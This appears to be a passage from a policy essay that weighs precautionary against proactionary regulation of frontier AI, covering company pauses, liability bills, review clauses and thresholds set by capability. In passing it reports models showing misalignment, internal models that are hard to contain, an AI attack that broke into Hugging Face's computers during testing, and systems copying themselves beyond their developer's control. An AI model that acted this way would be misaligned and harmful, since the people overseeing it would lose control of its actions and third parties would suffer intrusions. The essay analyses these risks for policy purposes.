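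These pauses show that a leading company can stop work when it has doubts. But OpenAI decided when to start each pause and when it had enough evidence to end it. A company can also withdraw a rule that becomes inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled this back in February 2026. Anthropic justified the change by pointing to what happens if one developer pauses alone. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every company, so by this reasoning none would ever commit itself to pausing.

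In August, leading AI companies signed a letter about "pacing" their progress. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

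On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They add that even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding.

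As written, this is strong precaution at every threshold and resembles the Statement on Superintelligence. But Altman and Brockman also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI's advice to governments is closer to Max More's, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. The two positions are compatible as long as a company can prove it is ready to cross each threshold. If it reaches a threshold where no proof is possible, it has to choose between them.

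### Building a system or only releasing it?

Many of these rules apply only once a company sells a system or offers it to the public. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU and California laws, covers models the company has released. It covers models used internally only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

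| Rule | Default | Who must prove what | If nobody can prove it | Does it cover building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence | Builders must win scientific consensus and public support | Permanent prohibition | Yes |
| Draft treaty, above 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | No proof is enough until the coalition raises the limit | Training stays illegal | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No sale | The provider must pass a conformity assessment | No sale | Mostly not |
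| White House accord | Building continues | Companies show their controls to auditors they hire | Not stated | Partly, through internal controls |
| California's 2025 law | Building continues | Developers disclose their plans but need not prove safety | Building continues | Partly |
| OpenAI's rule on alerts | Training continues until an alert | Staff must show that the alert is false | Training pauses | Yes |
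| OpenAI's proposed safety documentation | No further reinforcement learning | The developer must document the risks | Not stated | Yes, but not the earlier stages of training |

Rules about releasing AI models are suited to harms that happen only when customers use them, such as bad medical advice or help with a crime. They do little about loss of control, which can begin inside the company, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

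On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these stronger models were hard to contain. Staff were debating whether to keep them for internal use only, and some insiders thought training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

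Anthropic is right about this, and a ban on release could increase the danger. A company barred from selling its best model still has good reason to use it for research, including research on the next one. Outsiders would then know less about the model, and the company would still be exposed to the model's failures.

OpenAI's Critical category covers development, but a company usually discovers that a model is Critical by testing it, when much of the training is already over. A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it starts, so computation is a better basis for rules about building models, even though it measures danger less well.

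### Paying for the harm afterwards

Strict liability combines the two principles by letting a company build what it likes but making it pay for any harm, however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill of this kind for the most capable general-purpose AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would be liable if, over any 12-month period, its model killed a total of at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

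Under the bill, victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it had a defect or that the company was careless. The institute thinks outsiders cannot prove either, because the company holds the evidence. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from those copies. The bill would also void contracts that make smaller firms pay on the developer's behalf.

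This arrangement doesn't require anyone to prove beforehand that a system is safe or dangerous. A company that thinks its system is safe can go ahead, and it pays for the harm if it is wrong. But the company's assets limit how much it can pay. At $10 million per life, a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything after 100,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 100 million people would cost the company's owners no more, so liability gives them no additional reason to prevent the larger disaster.

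Strict liability can also block useful systems. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the company collects $2 billion, and would cause $3 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $7 billion overall, but under strict liability the company would have to pay for all the harm and would expect to lose $1 billion. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, partly because negligence law is more sensitive to benefits to other people.

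Negligence puts more of the burden of proof on victims, who must show what the company should have done differently. Ramakrishnan proposes a new rule to lighten this burden. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify, since breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it.

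According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit bears on the difference between building and releasing AI, because the harm came from a test and not from a product on sale. The model bill would probably not have applied, since no reported damage came near its thresholds. Foreseeability is also hard to judge for AI that nobody understands. A developer can argue that it could not have predicted what its agents did, and the state can answer that running them without knowing what they would do was careless. The warning signs in May and June should make the state's case easier here.

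Ramakrishnan thinks liability is not enough and is "in certain respects perverse". The threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from investigating or recording dangers, yet society depends on them to discover most of the risks. Strict liability might weaken this effect, since victims would not need to prove what the company knew, but a company would still have a reason not to find out that its model had caused a disaster. Ramakrishnan argues that no change in liability rules can fully solve the problem, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check before any harm occurs that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. This is sensible for the plain case, but a regulator would again have to decide what to do when the investigation is inconclusive.

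### Rules by use, by capability and by date

Lawmakers could limit precaution to dangerous uses, as the EU does. An AI system that helps diagnose cancer would have to meet a high standard, while one that recommends films would need almost no checks. This works when the use determines the harm, but less well for general-purpose models. Ebers, whom Vági cites, raises the same objection to it that Kaivanto raised to sandboxes. In the plain case, the danger would exist before anyone had chosen a use.

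A burden of proof that rises with capability is more promising. Weak systems could go ahead by default, somewhat stronger ones would need outside tests, and the strongest would need a safety case. The draft treaty, OpenAI's framework, and the proposal by Altman and Brockman all work roughly like this. This approach is close to More's principle below some level of capability and amounts to strong precaution above it.

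Evidence of safety becomes harder to produce as systems become more capable. If the burden of proof also rises with capability, no developer can pass above some level. A regulator should say openly that the rule is a ban above that level, and that better methods of assurance would raise the level. Someone also has to locate it before a company crosses it. The draft treaty would make training illegal at 10²⁴ FLOP, while the Future of Life Institute's bill starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times as much. The two rules have different purposes, but the gap suggests little agreement about where danger begins.

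The effect of a ban with a fixed review date depends on what happens if reviewers have learned nothing by that date. Under a sunset clause, the ban ends unless the legislature renews it, so those who want restrictions have to make their case again. A review clause instead keeps the ban in place unless the legislature lifts it, which leaves developers to argue for the change. A three-year ban on AI whose safety cannot be assured could therefore end after three years under a sunset clause or become permanent under a review clause.

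Review dates are still useful, because a legislature that has to vote cannot let a temporary ban become permanent by neglect. But a known end date also gives companies time to stockpile chips and plan very large training runs for the day the ban ends. The law would need to limit how much companies could scale up training at first once the ban ended.

### Do the two principles differ in practice?

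Holbrook and Briggle place both principles on a single scale of how much people should know before they act. The scale runs from a caricature of proaction, in which people release chemicals they know nothing about, to a caricature of precaution, in which all industry stops until everything is certain. Nobody defends either extreme. Max More accepts some restrictions, and supporters of precaution accept that inaction has risks too, so people could reach very similar policies from either principle.

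They also warn that people may invoke a principle to justify a decision they have already made for other reasons. Their example is the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that takes a precautionary view of fracking (injecting fluid underground to release oil and gas) but a proactionary view of wind and solar power. AI companies invite similar suspicion when they call for caution across the industry while continuing to build AI.

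Holbrook and Briggle want people to discuss the "burden of risk" instead of arguing about the burden of proof. This means deciding, for each technology, who has to reduce the uncertainty, who bears which possible harms, and who will limit the damage and how. In their view, the purpose of precaution is to turn uncertainty into a known risk before anyone acts, not to avoid risk.

Much of current AI policy supports their argument. OpenAI and the campaigners for prohibition disagree about a lot, but both want proof of safety before companies go beyond certain levels. California's disclosure rules and the White House audits would suit both cautious supporters of More's proactionary principle and mild supporters of the precautionary principle.

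The argument fails for a system that nobody can certify or recall. Suppose knowledge runs from 0 to 100 on Holbrook and Briggle's scale, and a proactionary regulator requires 30 before allowing a system while a precautionary one requires 80. If testing can raise knowledge to 90, both will eventually allow a safe system, and they differ only about the delay. If testing can never raise it above 50, the proactionary regulator allows the system and the precautionary one refuses it for good. The thresholds are 50 points apart in both cases, but in the second that difference of degree leads the regulators to opposite decisions.

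Precautionary and proactionary regulators could agree again if the system can be recalled. Max More would let people try a technology and remove what goes wrong, and a precautionary regulator might accept a supervised trial that it could end at any time. Recall becomes impossible once a system has copied itself to computers that its developer does not control, or once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The regulators could still agree to certify such a system, because both would accept good enough evidence in advance. They have no common ground only when the system can be neither recalled nor certified.

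Holbrook and Briggle's questions about the burden of risk are still useful. In the plain case, the developer can be made responsible for reducing the uncertainty but may be unable to. Everyone alive would bear the risk of catastrophe, and nobody could repair the damage afterwards. If precaution means turning uncertainty into a known risk before acting, as they propose, a regulator who follows it would never allow this system but could still allow a smaller one that the developer can switch off.
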